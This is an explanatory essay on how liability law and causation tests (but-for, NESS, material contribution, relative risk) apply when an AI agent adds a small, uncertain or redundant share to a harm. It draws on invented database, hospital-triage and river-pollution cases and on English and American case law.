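# Responsibility for harm when an AI agent's contribution is small, uncertain or redundant

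## Three ways an AI agent can make a harm slightly worse

When an AI agent helps cause harm, someone has to work out which people or companies are responsible, and for how much of it. An agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out steps towards a goal with limited human direction. If a company asks an agent to restore a database, for example, the agent inspects the files, writes and runs commands, and tries something else when they fail. A person may check the work only at the end, or not at all. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) uses the term broadly enough to include partly supervised systems, on the ground that the law has to deal with both these and unsupervised ones.

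An AI agent usually has a developer, who builds the system; a deployer, who puts it into service; and a user, who gives it tasks. One company can be all three. Deciding which of them is responsible is hard even when the agent plainly caused the whole harm. It is harder when the agent added a little to damage already under way, raised the chance of a harm that might have happened anyway, or was one of several causes that together were more than enough to produce the harm. In each case, a defendant can say, with some truth, that things would have turned out much the same without the agent.

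Real incidents tend to mix human and machine contributions. In October 2026, *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026) reported that an agent had deleted the final cut of a whole season of a Swedish reality competition. According to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*, the agent had access to the production server, which somebody must have granted. News reports seldom include the numbers needed to separate one contribution from another, so it helps to reason from invented cases where the numbers are known.

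### Added damage, raised probability, redundancy

In Case A, the agent adds to existing damage. A company holds 1,000 customer records, and an employee accidentally deletes 900 of them by running the wrong command. The company's AI agent then attempts a repair, which fails and deletes 50 more, leaving 50 records.

The agent's share of the loss is small, 50 records out of 950, or about 5%, though it is also half of the records that the employee's mistake had spared. By either measure the share is clear, because an investigator could list the 50 customers whose records the agent deleted. Lawyers call harm that can be separated in this way divisible. If the company went bankrupt because it lost its records, that harm would not be divisible, and it may well have been certain once the first 900 records were gone.

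In Case B, the agent raises the probability of a harm. A hospital's triage agent, which sorts arriving patients by urgency, places one patient too far down the queue. The delay raises the patient's risk of death from 30% to 45%, and the patient dies.

Of 100 such patients, 30 would die with prompt treatment and 45 with the delay. Assuming that the delay saves nobody, 30 of those 45 would have died anyway and 15 would have lived. Nobody can tell which group this patient belonged to, so the probability that the delay made the difference is 15 in 45, or one in three. The delay made either the whole difference between life and death for this patient or none, so it was not a small contribution in the sense of Case A.

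The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) describes a similar case. A bomb explodes if a Geiger counter registers enough clicks from a radioactive source within ten minutes, and a dial sets how many clicks are enough. Someone turns the dial so that an explosion becomes more likely, and the bomb goes off. Turning the dial seems to be a cause of the explosion, even though the bomb might have exploded anyway, though that would have been very unlikely. The philosopher David Lewis therefore proposed that an event depends on an act if, without the act, the chance of the event would have been "much less". The definition contains no number, so it doesn't settle whether 30% is much less than 45%.

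The bomb also differs from the patient in that radioactive decay is random, as far as physicists can tell. The patient's 30% may be random too, or it may only reflect what the doctors didn't know. For example, the illness may already have been untreatable when the patient arrived, in which case prompt care would have achieved nothing.

Case C is about redundancy. Three plants stand on a river, and an AI agent runs one of them. Each plant discharges one unit of waste on the same day. The fish can survive one unit but not two, so the three units kill them.

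Removing the agent's plant leaves two units, which is enough to kill the fish. The same is true of removing either of the other plants. Removing all three saves the fish. So if a cause has to be something without which the harm would not have happened, no single plant caused the fish to die, even though the three together did.

Case C is an instance of overdetermination, where several causes are present and fewer of them would have been enough to produce the harm. In the textbook example, two fires, each big enough to burn down a house, merge and burn it down together. Case C differs because no plant could have killed the fish alone, but courts impose liability in such cases too, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, which covers the English-speaking legal tradition and lists cases where any two of three factors would have been enough.

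Courts are less consistent when one cause is enough to produce the harm by itself and another is too small to matter alone. Suppose one plant discharged two units, which was enough to cause the harm, and the agent's plant discharged one, which was not. The larger polluter would be liable. Courts have decided both ways on the smaller one, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the law, which gives the example of a victim with one mortal and one lesser stab wound.

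Preemption is easy to confuse with overdetermination. It happens when one cause brings about the harm before a second, which would also have done so, can take effect. If the two fires arrive at different times, the first burns the house down and the second arrives after it is gone. Courts hold only the person behind the first fire liable. Timing can change Case C in the same way. If the agent's plant opened its valve an hour after the fish were dead, its operator has a far better defence than the operator of a plant whose waste mixed with the other plants' waste before the fish died.

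### What a claimant has to prove

Companies that supply AI systems to each other mostly use contracts to settle who bears which loss. When no contract covers the harm, as with a hospital patient or people who fish in a river, those harmed usually seek compensation under the law of negligence. A claimant must prove four things: the defendant owed a duty of care, the defendant breached it, the breach caused the harm, and the damage is of a kind the law recognises. Some lists add that the loss must have been foreseeable.

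In Case B, the duty is easy to establish. A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, a law firm's account of English law, gives the example of a radiologist, who owes the patient a duty of care whether or not they use AI to read the scan. A developer's duties are different. Herbosch names two for people who make software: to make it reliable, and to give users adequate instructions for using it reliably.

Breach is harder to prove, because a wrong output isn't enough to establish it. All AI agents make errors, and the legal test is whether the people around the agent acted as a reasonable person in their position would have. The breach might be that the hospital never tested the agent on patients with these symptoms. For the next element, causation, the claimant must then show that this omission caused the death. Showing that the agent's ranking caused it would not be enough if proper testing would have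 missed the fault anyway.

Causation has two parts, factual and legal. Courts normally decide factual causation with the but-for test, which is whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct. Legal causation, which American lawyers call proximate cause, requires a connection close enough to justify liability. One American case shows why courts require both. A railway carelessly delayed a train, and much later, far down the line, a flood struck it. The delay meets the but-for test, because without it the train would have been elsewhere. But the train met the flood by coincidence, and there is no liability for coincidences of that sort. In deciding legal causation, courts also consider whether the harm was foreseeable and whether another person's deliberate act came in between. Legal theorists disagree about whether legal causation is really a question of causation or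 one of policy. In Cases A, B and C, the main difficulty is with factual causation.

The last element is the standard of proof. In a civil case, the claimant must prove each disputed fact on the balance of probabilities, which means showing that it is more likely than not to have happened. 4BC's *Re B (Children)* lists a 2008 decision of the House of Lords, then the highest court in the United Kingdom, as a leading judgment on this standard. The case concerned child protection, but Lord Hoffmann wrote in general terms in *In re B (Children)* that, for a fact that someone has to prove, "the only values are 0 and 1". A court that thinks a fact 51% likely treats it as having happened. If the court is left in doubt, the party with the burden of proof loses.

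Under the ordinary rule, the family in Case B recovers nothing for the death, however careless the hospital was, because a one-in-three chance that the delay caused it is less than the required more than half. Some courts instead compensate a lost chance of recovery in some kinds of case. If the delay had raised the risk from 30% to 65%, it would have caused 35 of every 65 deaths, about 54%, and the family would recover in full.

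### Why the AI system is not a defendant

An AI system currently has no legal personality, so it cannot owe anyone a duty, and nobody can sue it or collect damages from it. That could change, since legislators have given legal personality to companies, which aren't human either. Herbosch cites a proposal by the legal scholar Alicia Lai to do something similar for AI. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which publishes non-binding statements on how English law applies to new technology, issued one on AI harms in July 2026. According to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), the taskforce reasons that because AI lacks legal personality, responsibility must fall on the people and firms that develop, deploy and use it.

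An employer is vicariously liable for wrongs that employees commit in their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains why the taskforce rejects applying this rule to AI agents. One party can be vicariously liable only for another legal person who is itself liable, and an agent is not a legal person. So the hospital in Case B isn't vicariously liable for its triage agent in the way it would be for a triage nurse.

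Hospitals owe their patients a non-delegable duty, which is a duty to keep them safe that the hospital cannot pass on to someone else. On the taskforce's analysis, a hospital is therefore likely to be liable when an AI tool causes the kind of harm the hospital had to guard against, even if the hospital chose and used the tool carefully. The hospital could then seek a contribution from the developer. The family would no longer need to prove that the hospital was careless, but they would still need to prove that the delay caused the death, and their claim failed on that point.

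Under California Civil Code section 1714.46, which took effect on 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Defendants may still bring evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. In Case C, the operator of the agent's plant therefore cannot use the defence that the agent opened the valve and no human did. The operator can still argue that the fish would have died anyway, and the difficulty in the case comes from that argument.

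Whittaker's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* summarises the taskforce's view that careless users and developers of narrow, specialised applications are likely to be liable for foreseeable harm, while developers of general-purpose models mostly are not, at least for uses they could not foresee. Separate apportionment rules determine how several liable parties divide the damages.

### A court, a regulator and a developer want different answers

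A court in a civil case has to decide who pays. A regulator, or an evaluator who tests AI systems and studies incidents, wants to know what happened and how bad it was. The developer wants to know what to change. The three cases show that the answers to these questions can differ widely, though people often treat an answer to one as an answer to the others.

In Case B the court may well order no payment. But a regulator who looked at 1,000 patients with the same delay would expect about 150 extra deaths, which is a serious finding even though no single family could prove its claim. The developer therefore has a strong reason to fix the ranking even if the court orders no payment.

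In Case A the court puts a value on 50 records. The regulator may care less about those 50 than about the agent's ability to delete live customer data during a repair, when only 100 records were left. The developer might respond by having agents work on a copy of the data.

In Case C, correcting the agent at one plant would not save any fish the next time, because the other two plants would still discharge two units between them. At least two plants would have to stop discharging. If the same developer's agent ran all three, one software change could stop them. Otherwise, the remedy would have to come from someone with authority over the whole river.

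### Five views of who answers for what

Lawyers and philosophers have defended five main views about such cases. The first, the but-for test, holds a party responsible only for harm that would not have happened without its act. The second, the NESS test, counts an act as a cause if it was a necessary element of some set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the harm. The third measures responsibility on a scale from 0 to 1, with a lower number the more other facts would have to change before the act became decisive. The fourth, proportional liability, makes defendants pay damages in proportion to the probability that they caused the harm. The fifth, held by some moral philosophers, is that taking part in a harm can be wrong even if the harm would have been exactly the same without the participant.

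## The view that responsibility requires making a difference

On the first of the five views, which courts use by default, the but-for test decides whether the defendant's conduct was a cause of the harm. If the harm would have happened anyway, the conduct was not a cause, however careless the defendant was. Otherwise it was a cause, and a defendant who meets the other conditions of liability pays for the whole harm.

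Baroness Hale, one of the five judges in the House of Lords case *Gregg v. Scott* (2005), illustrated the all-or-nothing rule for damages with a lost leg worth £100,000. The defendant pays the full £100,000 if their negligence probably caused the loss, and nothing if it probably didn't. A judge who is 60% sure that it did does not reduce the damages by 40%. Hale thought this suited both sides, since claimants keep their full damages and defendants don't pay for a 20% or 30% chance that they did the harm.

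The main argument for the test is that nobody should pay for harm that would have happened anyway. Damages are meant to put claimants in the position they would have been in without the wrong. If that position would have been the same, the defendant has not made them worse off, and a payment would be a fine for carelessness. Hale similarly argued that punishment and deterrence belong to criminal law, while negligence law compensates people whom a wrong has harmed.

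Another argument is based on accuracy. Suppose that 45 patients die after the delay in Case B and all 45 families sue. If the court dismisses every claim, it wrongly decides the 15 in which the delay made the difference. If it allows every claim, it wrongly decides the other 30. Deciding some claims by lottery would give a number in between. In general, if the probability that the defendant caused the harm is p, a verdict for the claimant is wrong with probability 1 − p and a verdict for the defendant is wrong with probability p. The court therefore makes the fewest mistakes by finding for the claimant only when p is above one half.

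That argument treats all mistakes as equally bad and ignores who suffers them. In Case B the families suffer all 15 mistakes, and the hospital never pays, however often it repeats the error. Lord Phillips accepted in 2011 that under this test some defendants pay for damage they did not cause and others avoid paying for damage they did cause. The High Court of Justice quoted this passage in *Shaikh Abdul Rehman & Ors v Secretary of State for Health* (2026).

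### Patients who would probably have done no better

In *Barnett v Chelsea and Kensington Hospital Management Committee* (1968), a night watchman with arsenic poisoning went to a hospital, which negligently sent him home. He died, and his widow sued. Her claim failed because the judge was satisfied that the watchman would have died even if the hospital had admitted him. According to the Law Gazette, nobody could have given him the antidote in time. If the aim is compensation, this result is hard to dispute, because the evidence left little doubt that proper care would not have saved him.

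*Hotson v East Berkshire* (1987) fits this view less comfortably. A boy broke his hip falling out of a tree, and the hospital missed the fracture for five days. The joint lost its blood supply and never recovered. McGregor (2009) explains in *McGregor on Damages* that even prompt treatment would have left a 75% risk of the disability, which the delay turned into a certainty. The trial judge and the Court of Appeal awarded the boy damages for the 25% chance he had lost.

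The House of Lords unanimously overturned that award. Whether the fall had left enough blood vessels intact to save the joint was a fact about the past, already settled when the boy reached the hospital, and the probability was 75% that too few had survived. The court therefore treated the joint as doomed from the start, so there was no chance for the hospital to take away.

Malcolm Gregg's case fitted that reasoning less easily. In 1994 his doctor negligently mistook a cancerous lump under his arm for harmless fatty tissue, which delayed his treatment by nine months. The Court of Appeal's *Gregg v Scott* (2002) sets out an expert's calculation from the trial. Of 100 such patients treated promptly, 55 would go into complete remission after the first chemotherapy and 4 more by another route. Of those 59, 40% would relapse, leaving 35. Later treatment would save another 7, so 42 would survive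 for ten years. With the delay, Gregg's chance of surviving that long was 25%.

Since 42% is less than half, the trial judge held that Gregg would probably not have been cured anyway, and dismissed the claim. The House of Lords upheld the decision by three votes to two.

Lord Hoffmann, in the majority, reasoned that the course of Gregg's disease had a definite cause, even if medical science could not identify it. On this view Gregg's outcome, like that of the boy in *Hotson*, was fixed but unknown, and the burden of proof was on him. Hoffmann also thought Parliament should decide whether to allow compensation for merely possible causation, because it would be a large change with major consequences for insurers and the National Health Service.

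Hale worried more about ordinary cases, because a claimant can redescribe almost any lost outcome as a lost chance of that outcome. If claimants could choose between the two descriptions, those whose chance was above 50% would recover in full and the rest would recover something, so defendants would nearly always pay. If courts compensated only lost chances, people who now recover in full would get less.

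The third judge in the majority, Lord Phillips, thought Gregg's claim was a poor test case because Gregg was still alive and by then seemed likely to survive. The delay had apparently made his cure more painful without preventing it. Phillips left open whether a patient who had already suffered the bad outcome might deserve damages in proportion to the added risk. The patient in Case B has died, so *Gregg* is a weaker precedent against the patient's family than its result suggests.

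Lord Nicholls, dissenting, called it irrational to treat losing a 55% prospect of recovery as a real loss and losing a 45% prospect as none, and said that this would make a doctor's duty to patients with poor odds hollow. He also saw a difficulty with Hoffmann's idea that there was a hidden fact about what prompt treatment would have done for Gregg. A past event either happened or it didn't, but neither the prompt treatment nor its results ever happened.

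This disagreement is fundamental to the but-for view. If Hoffmann is right, there is always an answer to whether the harm would have happened anyway, and the 50% threshold is a sensible way of guessing it. But if some outcomes are truly open until they happen, there may be no answer to guess. The argument from accuracy would then have no basis in those cases, because neither verdict would be correct.

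### A drug that only contributed to a death

The same test can decide how long someone spends in prison. Joshua Banka died in 2010 after bingeing on several drugs, including heroin he had bought from Marcus Burrage. Under federal law, a dealer faces at least 20 years if a death "results from" the use of the drug. Two medical experts testified that the heroin had contributed to the death. Neither could say that Banka would have lived without it, though one thought his death would have been much less likely. The trial judge told the jury that a contribution was enough, and Burrage was sentenced to 20 years.

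In *Burrage v. United States* (2014), all nine justices of the U.S. Supreme Court voted to reverse that conviction. Justice Scalia's opinion rests on the ordinary meaning of the words. If a baseball team wins 1–0, its victory resulted from the one home run. If it wins 5–2, nobody would say that the victory resulted from an early home run it didn't need to win.

Scalia also objected that nobody could say how large a contribution had to be. He asked whether it would be enough if the drug made death 50% more likely, or 15%, or 5%. The government's lawyers excluded causes that were "too insubstantial" but could not say where the line fell. Scalia's first figure matches Case B, where the delay raises the risk of death from 30% to 45%. State courts that accept a "substantial" or "contributing" factor have applied the idea in conflicting ways. A Texas court in 1893 counted a material contribution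 even if other causes would have produced the result on their own, while an Arkansas court in 1991 refused to count an act that was clearly too small to cause the result on its own when the other causes were clearly enough.

*Burrage* is strong evidence that the but-for test is easier to state and apply than its rivals. It is weaker evidence about who should pay in a civil case, because the justices were interpreting one criminal statute under a rule that resolves doubts in the defendant's favour. Scalia noted that Congress could have written "contributes to" instead. Burrage also remained guilty of selling the heroin.

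### How statistics meet the 50% threshold

When the evidence is statistical, there is a simple way to connect it with the but-for test. Divide the risk of harm with the defendant's conduct by the risk without it, and call the result the relative risk, or RR. In Case B it is 45 divided by 30, or 1.5. The attributable fraction is the share of the harm among exposed people that exceeds what would have happened without the exposure:

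attributable fraction = (RR − 1) / RR

For Case B this gives 0.5 / 1.5, or one third, which matches the 15 extra deaths out of 45. The fraction passes one half only when RR is greater than 2, so a court that relies on it is in effect requiring the defendant to have more than doubled the risk. None of the patients above comes close:

| Case | Risk with proper care | Risk after the error | RR | Attributable fraction |
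|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Barnett* | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 0% |
| *Gregg* | 58% | 75% | 1.29 | 23% |
| *Hotson* | 75% | 100% | 1.33 | 25% |
| Case B | 30% | 45% | 1.50 | 33% |
| Case B with a worse delay | 30% | 65% | 2.17 | 54% |

The family's claim in Case B fails because, among patients who die after delayed treatment, only one in three would have lived with prompt treatment. The 70% chance of survival with prompt treatment is the wrong figure to use, because it covers everyone who arrives at the hospital in this condition. Most of the delayed patients survive, so this patient's death is itself evidence that the patient was among the sicker ones. A court that stopped at the 70% figure would find for the family. Lord Nicholls seems to have understood the English rule in this way, because he wrote that a patient whose chance of recovery fell from 60% to 40% could obtain compensation.

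The court needs the probability that this particular patient, who was treated late and died, would have lived with prompt treatment. The computer scientist Judea Pearl calls this the probability of necessity. It equals the attributable fraction only under certain conditions.

One assumption is that the delayed patients are otherwise comparable with those who got prompt care. If delays happen mostly on crowded nights, when the doctors are also overworked, some of the extra deaths come from the crowding.

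Another condition is monotonicity, meaning that the delay never saves anyone. Suppose instead that prompt treatment involves a risky operation, and that 10 of every 100 patients would die with prompt treatment but live if it came late. If 20 patients die either way and the delay kills 25, there are still 30 deaths with prompt treatment and 45 without it. The delay now makes the difference in 25 of the 45 deaths, or 56%, so the family should win. The death rates alone are compatible with any probability of necessity from one third to 100%.

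Monotonicity is usually a fair assumption for a simple delay. It is much less safe when a hospital replaces a triage nurse with an AI agent, because the agent will move some patients up the queue and others down. The overall death rate might not change, giving a relative risk of 1, even though some patients who died would have survived under the nurse.

The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins have pointed out that timing is a further problem. The attributable fraction counts extra deaths within some period, such as a month. It leaves out people who would have died within the month anyway but died sooner because of the delay. If the delay shortened the lives of 10 of the 30 patients who would have died anyway, it harmed 25 of the 45, again more than half, though the damages for those 10 might be small.

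Preventing harm in some patients or hastening death in others makes the fraction too low. So if the groups are comparable, a relative risk above 2 shows that causation was more likely than not, but a relative risk below 2 doesn't show the opposite. A court that dismisses every claim with a relative risk below 2 treats missing information as if it favoured the defendant.

Averages can also hide differences between patients. Suppose that half of the patients in Case B are old and half are young, and that the delay raises the risk from 50% to 60% for the old and from 10% to 30% for the young. The average risk still rises from 30% to 45%, but the relative risk is 1.2 for the old and 3 for the young, so only a young patient's family would win.

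Something like this happened to Gregg. According to the Court of Appeal, his expert first put his chance of surviving ten years with prompt treatment at 84%, far above the threshold. Then a study of 78 patients suggested that people with his subtype did much worse. Only 25 patients had that subtype, and the experts were unsure how far to rely on so small a sample. The figure fell to 42%, partly because the expert allowed for the study.

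For reasons like these, Gentry argues in *Damned Causation* that American judges should not use a fixed threshold to keep claims from a jury. One of Gentry's examples uses research in which driving 1% faster raised the chance of a crash by 2%. If that relation holds at higher speeds, a driver in a 70 mph zone would have to reach 105 mph to double the risk. Under a threshold of doubled risk, a jury could not blame speeding for a crash at 90 mph.

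That would be absurd, but mainly because a crash leaves other evidence. Investigators can start from the statistic, then measure the skid marks and work out whether a slower car would have stopped in time. Gentry similarly distinguishes harms that leave evidence of whether they were avoidable from harms that don't. In a death like the one in Case B, the statistic may be nearly all the evidence there is. The criticism of the threshold then has less force, provided that the statistic applies to the patient.

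### Fifty records and three plants

The but-for test is easy to apply to Case A. Without the agent's failed repair, the company would still have the 50 records that the agent deleted, and it would still have lost the other 900. The agent therefore caused the loss of 50 records. If losing the 900 was already certain to bankrupt the company, the agent did not cause the bankruptcy.

Under this test, a contribution that makes the difference counts as a cause of the whole harm, however small it is. Suppose the company could have survived the loss of 900 records but not of 950. Then the agent's 50 records made the difference, and the agent was a cause of the whole bankruptcy. Scalia gave a similar example in *Burrage*, of a dose of poison that kills a man already weakened by several diseases.

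The test also can't divide a loss between several causes. Without the employee's mistake there would have been no repair, so the employee is a but-for cause of all 950 deletions, including the agent's 50. If each party's share were the harm that would not have happened without that party, the shares would total 1,000 records, but the company lost only 950.

Case C is much worse for the view. Any two of the plants would have killed the fish without the third, so the test counts none of them as a cause. Yet if only two plants had discharged, the test would have counted each as a cause, so the third plant's waste gives all three operators a defence. Scalia's baseball game has the same problem. In a 5–2 win, the team would still have won without any one of its five runs, so by his reasoning the victory did not result from any of them.

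One reply is that such cases are rare and courts can make an exception for them. *Burrage* mentions the usual exception, which covers two causes that are each enough alone, such as a stabbing and a shooting that would each have been fatal. The justices neither accepted nor rejected it, since nobody had testified that the heroin alone would have killed Banka. But this exception doesn't cover Case C, because no plant discharged enough to kill the fish alone. English courts make a different exception, for a material contribution to a disease. A court that makes either exception accepts that something other than making a difference can be enough for liability.

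Other defenders keep the test but describe the harm more precisely. Perhaps three units of waste killed the fish at noon, and two would have killed them at one o'clock. Then the agent's plant made a difference, because without it the fish would not have died at noon. This reply works only if the extra waste sped up the deaths. Even then, the difference is one hour of life for the fish, and compensation for an hour is worth very little to the people who fish there.

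The defender could go further and count every detail of how the fish died, including the exact mixture of chemicals in their bodies, but then too many things would count as causes. Suppose a farmer upstream releases clean water, which dilutes the waste and keeps the fish alive for a few more minutes. Without the clean water, the fish would not have died at exactly the moment they did, so on this description the farmer caused their deaths. To avoid that result, the defender has to say which details matter, and the but-for test provides no way to decide.

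The most promising reply is to treat the wrongdoers as a group. The three plants together are a but-for cause, since without them the fish would have lived. *Burrage* discusses a version of this reply from Prosser and Keeton's textbook on American tort law: if several people's combined conduct is a but-for cause, but testing each person's conduct separately would clear them all, each person's conduct counts as a cause. This rule gives the intuitive answer in Case C. But the textbook acknowledged in 1984 that no court had approved the rule, and in *Burrage* the Supreme Court declined to read a functionally identical one into the drug statute.

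This view also needs a rule for who belongs to the group. Suppose a small farm leaks a thousandth of a unit into the river on the same day. The three plants and the farm are together also a but-for cause, so the farm seems as responsible as the plants. A defender can exclude the farm by counting only the smallest groups whose absence would have saved the fish. Any two of the plants form such a group, but the farm belongs to none, because removing it along with one plant still leaves two units in the river.

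With that restriction, the group reply gives sensible results, but it changes the view it was meant to defend. The operator of the agent's plant is now liable because the plant belongs to a pair whose joint shutdown would have saved the fish, even though shutting down that plant alone would have saved none.

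## The view that being part of a sufficient set is enough

Any two of the three plants in Case C discharge enough waste to kill the fish, and the agent's plant belongs to two of those pairs. On this view, its discharge is therefore a cause of the deaths, even though the fish would have died without it. The view rests on the NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set") test. The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré supplied the main idea in *Causation in the Law* (1959). Richard Wright, an American legal scholar, developed it into a test in articles published in 1985 and 1988, and answered its critics in 2011.

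*The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (Beckers 2020) quotes Wright's definition of a cause as something "necessary for the sufficiency of a set of existing antecedent conditions". The conditions in the set must all have been present and must together be enough to produce the result. The rest of the set must not be enough without the cause.

To apply this to the agent's plant, an investigator can take background conditions for granted, such as the fish being in the river, and try each set of plants that includes it:

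| Plants in the set | Enough to kill the fish? | Enough without the agent's plant? |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's plant | No | No |
| Agent's plant and the second plant | Yes | No |
| Agent's plant and the third plant | Yes | No |
| All three plants | Yes | Yes |

The two pairs each meet both requirements, though one pair would be enough. The agent's discharge is therefore a cause and, by the same reasoning, so are the other two discharges.

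The investigator may leave the third plant out of a set even though it did discharge waste. Wright calls a condition that passes the NESS test weakly necessary, meaning that some set of conditions is sufficient only with it included. A but-for cause is strongly necessary, because the result would not have happened without it. Beckers proves that every but-for cause also passes the NESS test, so replacing the but-for test with the NESS test can add causes but never removes any.

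The NESS test is less help to the family in Case B, because it defines what a cause is and their difficulty is finding out whether the delay was one. If prompt treatment would have saved the patient, the illness and the delay together form a sufficient set, and the delay is a cause. If the illness was already untreatable, the delay may have done nothing. The chance that the delay was a cause is therefore at least one in three, and higher if the delay also did some of the damage in patients who would have died anyway.

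### Large discharges and trivial ones

Suppose again that one plant discharges two units and the agent's plant discharges one. The larger discharge is enough by itself, so no set that includes it needs the agent's unit. The agent's unit alone is not enough, so on this description the agent's plant is not a cause.

Wright would say that a plant that discharged two units also discharged at least one, and that this one unit plus the agent's unit is enough to kill the fish. Without the agent's unit, that set would not be enough, so the agent's plant is a cause. The test's answer therefore depends on whether the investigator may divide the larger discharge.

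The problem with dividing contributions is that even tiny or unneeded ones can then count as causes. Suppose that exactly two units are needed to kill the fish, and the small farm leaks a thousandth of a unit into the river. The agent's unit, 999 thousandths of the second plant's unit and the farm's thousandth add up to two, and they fall short without the farm's thousandth, so the farm counts as a cause of the deaths. In Case A, if losing 800 records was enough to bankrupt the company, the agent's 50 deletions and 750 of the employee's 900 form a sufficient set, so the agent counts as having helped to cause a bankruptcy that was already certain.

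Under section 27 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, if several acts occur at the same time and each would have caused the harm alone, each is a factual cause. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and academics, publishes the Restatement, which American courts often follow but don't have to. The section's wording fits two fires better than Case C, but the official commentary extends it to an act that is necessary to at least one sufficient set. In the commentary's example, three people independently lean on a car parked at the edge of a mountain, and the car goes over. The force of any two would have been enough, so all three are causes. The operator of the agent's plant is in the same position as each of those people.

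Section 36 removes liability for anyone whose negligence made only a trivial contribution to such a set. The farm is still a factual cause, but its owner isn't liable. A plant that supplied one of three units could hardly use this defence. The agent in Case A, which made 50 of the 950 deletions, might try to use it. The section doesn't give a percentage at which a contribution stops being trivial.

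The exclusion applies only when the harm is overdetermined. If the plants had brought the river to just below the fatal level and the farm's leak had pushed it past that level, the leak would be a but-for cause and section 36 would not protect the farmer. So the same small leak can make the farmer liable for all of the harm or none of it, depending on how much the plants discharged. A defendant whose AI agent added very little therefore has a reason to prove that the other causes were enough to produce the harm without it.

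### "Guilty" and "innocent" dust

The House of Lords reached a related rule in an industrial disease case, *Bonnington Castings v Wardlaw* (1956). A foundry worker had developed pneumoconiosis, a lung disease, after inhaling silica dust from two sources. Lawyers call the dust from a pneumatic hammer "innocent" because his employer could not have prevented it. The "guilty" dust came from swing grinders whose extraction system the employer had allowed to clog. The House of Lords held the employer liable because the guilty dust was more than negligible and, in Lord Reid's words, "did help to produce the disease".

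This is the material contribution rule, and at first it departed little from the but-for test. Pneumoconiosis gets worse with every dose, so without the dust the employer was at fault for, the worker would have had a milder disease. The employer paid for the whole disease only because its lawyers never argued for a smaller share. In later cases about divisible diseases, courts have made each defendant pay only for the part it caused.

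The Court of Appeal went further in *Bailey v Ministry of Defence* (2008). A hospital patient was too weak to cope when she vomited, and her heart stopped. Her weakness came partly from negligent care and partly from pancreatitis, which was nobody's fault. Doctors could not tell how likely she would have been to avoid the cardiac arrest with proper care, but they could tell that the poor care had contributed more than negligibly to her weakness. The court held that this was enough to establish causation. In *Williams v Bermuda Hospitals Board* (2016), where a hospital delayed treating a patient who developed sepsis, the Privy Council applied the rule to causes that operated one after the other.

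A cardiac arrest is an indivisible harm, meaning it can't be split into portions, and for years judges disagreed about whether the rule covered such harms. The Court of Appeal settled the point in *Holmes v Poeton Holdings* in 2023, holding that a defendant who materially contributes to an indivisible injury is liable for all of it. Holmes had cleaned engineering parts with the solvent TCE for 15 years and later developed Parkinson's disease, according to ICLR's *Holmes v Poeton Holdings Ltd* (2023). Crown Office Chambers' *The material contribution test and indivisible injury* (2023) explains that Holmes still lost because a claimant must first prove that the substance can cause the disease, and the evidence showed only that TCE was a risk factor.

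In the leading judgment, Lord Justice Stuart-Smith illustrated the rule with a simplified model of the brain. A man has 100 units of a certain kind of neuron and gets Parkinson's disease because he has lost 70. If the solvent destroyed 35 of them, a court could easily find a material contribution. If it destroyed one, the answer is "not obvious". In Holmes's own case, the solvent could have destroyed anywhere from none to 70.

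The illustration leaves out how many units the man could have lost and stayed well. If he would have stayed well after losing 69, then every lost unit was necessary for his illness, and the solvent meets the but-for test. The material contribution rule is needed only if he lost more units than it took to make him ill. If losing 60 would have been enough, then no single unit was necessary, but each belongs to many sets of 60 that were sufficient.

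*A Source of Material Confusion* (2025), a case note in the *Cambridge Law Journal*, objects that nobody can identify which lost neuron triggered the disease, so it is irrelevant whether the defendant destroyed one or 69. One reply, based on the NESS test, is that if the neurons acted together, there was no single trigger to identify. The note's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that a defendant responsible for a small part of an indivisible injury has to pay for the whole, however uncertain the size of that part. The judges in *Holmes* saw that this might be unfair where causes are overdetermined, and left the question for a case that raised it, as Case C would.

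### Contributing to a harm and contributing to a risk

In January 2026, the High Court considered how far the rule extends in *Rehman v Secretary of State for Health and Social Care*. The 23 claims concerned care home residents who died after catching Covid-19 in the first wave of the pandemic. Government guidance had not required homes to isolate new arrivals who had no symptoms. The families argued that infection depends on the dose of virus a person inhales, and that infectious arrivals had added "guilty" virus to the air, as the swing grinders had added guilty dust.

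Master Davison, the judge, assumed in the families' favour that virus particles from several sources could act together. He dismissed the Covid claims anyway, because the families had conceded that they could not prove that guilty particles had contributed at all to their relatives' infections. The foundry worker's case was different because he had certainly inhaled guilty dust, and all the dust he inhaled helped to produce his disease. Extra virus in a care home makes infection more likely, but a resident may have caught the disease entirely from another source. If a higher risk were enough, a care worker who didn't wear a mask for one day might be responsible for every later infection in the home.

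The NESS test supports that distinction. A sufficient set contains only conditions that were actually present, so virus that a resident never inhaled was not part of the set that caused their infection. English courts do accept an increased risk as enough in a narrow group of cases, chiefly those involving the asbestos cancer mesothelioma, under an exception named after *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services*. Master Davison held that the claims over residents' infections fell outside this exception.

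The family in Case B might try to show that their case falls on the right side of this line by calling a doctor to testify that the hours without treatment had weakened the patient, as poor care had weakened the patient in *Bailey*. A 2025 decision is an obstacle to that argument.

The Court of Appeal case *Misa Zgonec-Rozej & Ors v Dr Stephen Pereira* (2025) concerned John Jones, a barrister who died in 2016 while a voluntary patient at a psychiatric hospital. The trial judge found that Jones had taken his own life and that his psychiatrist, Pereira, had been negligent in three ways. Pereira had gone on leave for three weeks without telling Jones, had briefed his replacement badly, and had been slow to arrange individual therapy when he returned. But the judge did not think that better care would probably have prevented the death. It was uncertain whether Jones would have had a session in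 his last week, whether it would have given him hope, and whether that hope would have been enough.

On appeal, the family's barrister argued that a claimant could rely on material contribution instead of the but-for test, even when a court can apply that test. The judges rejected this, holding that the material contribution rule "does not arise" if the evidence allows a court to answer the but-for question in either side's favour.

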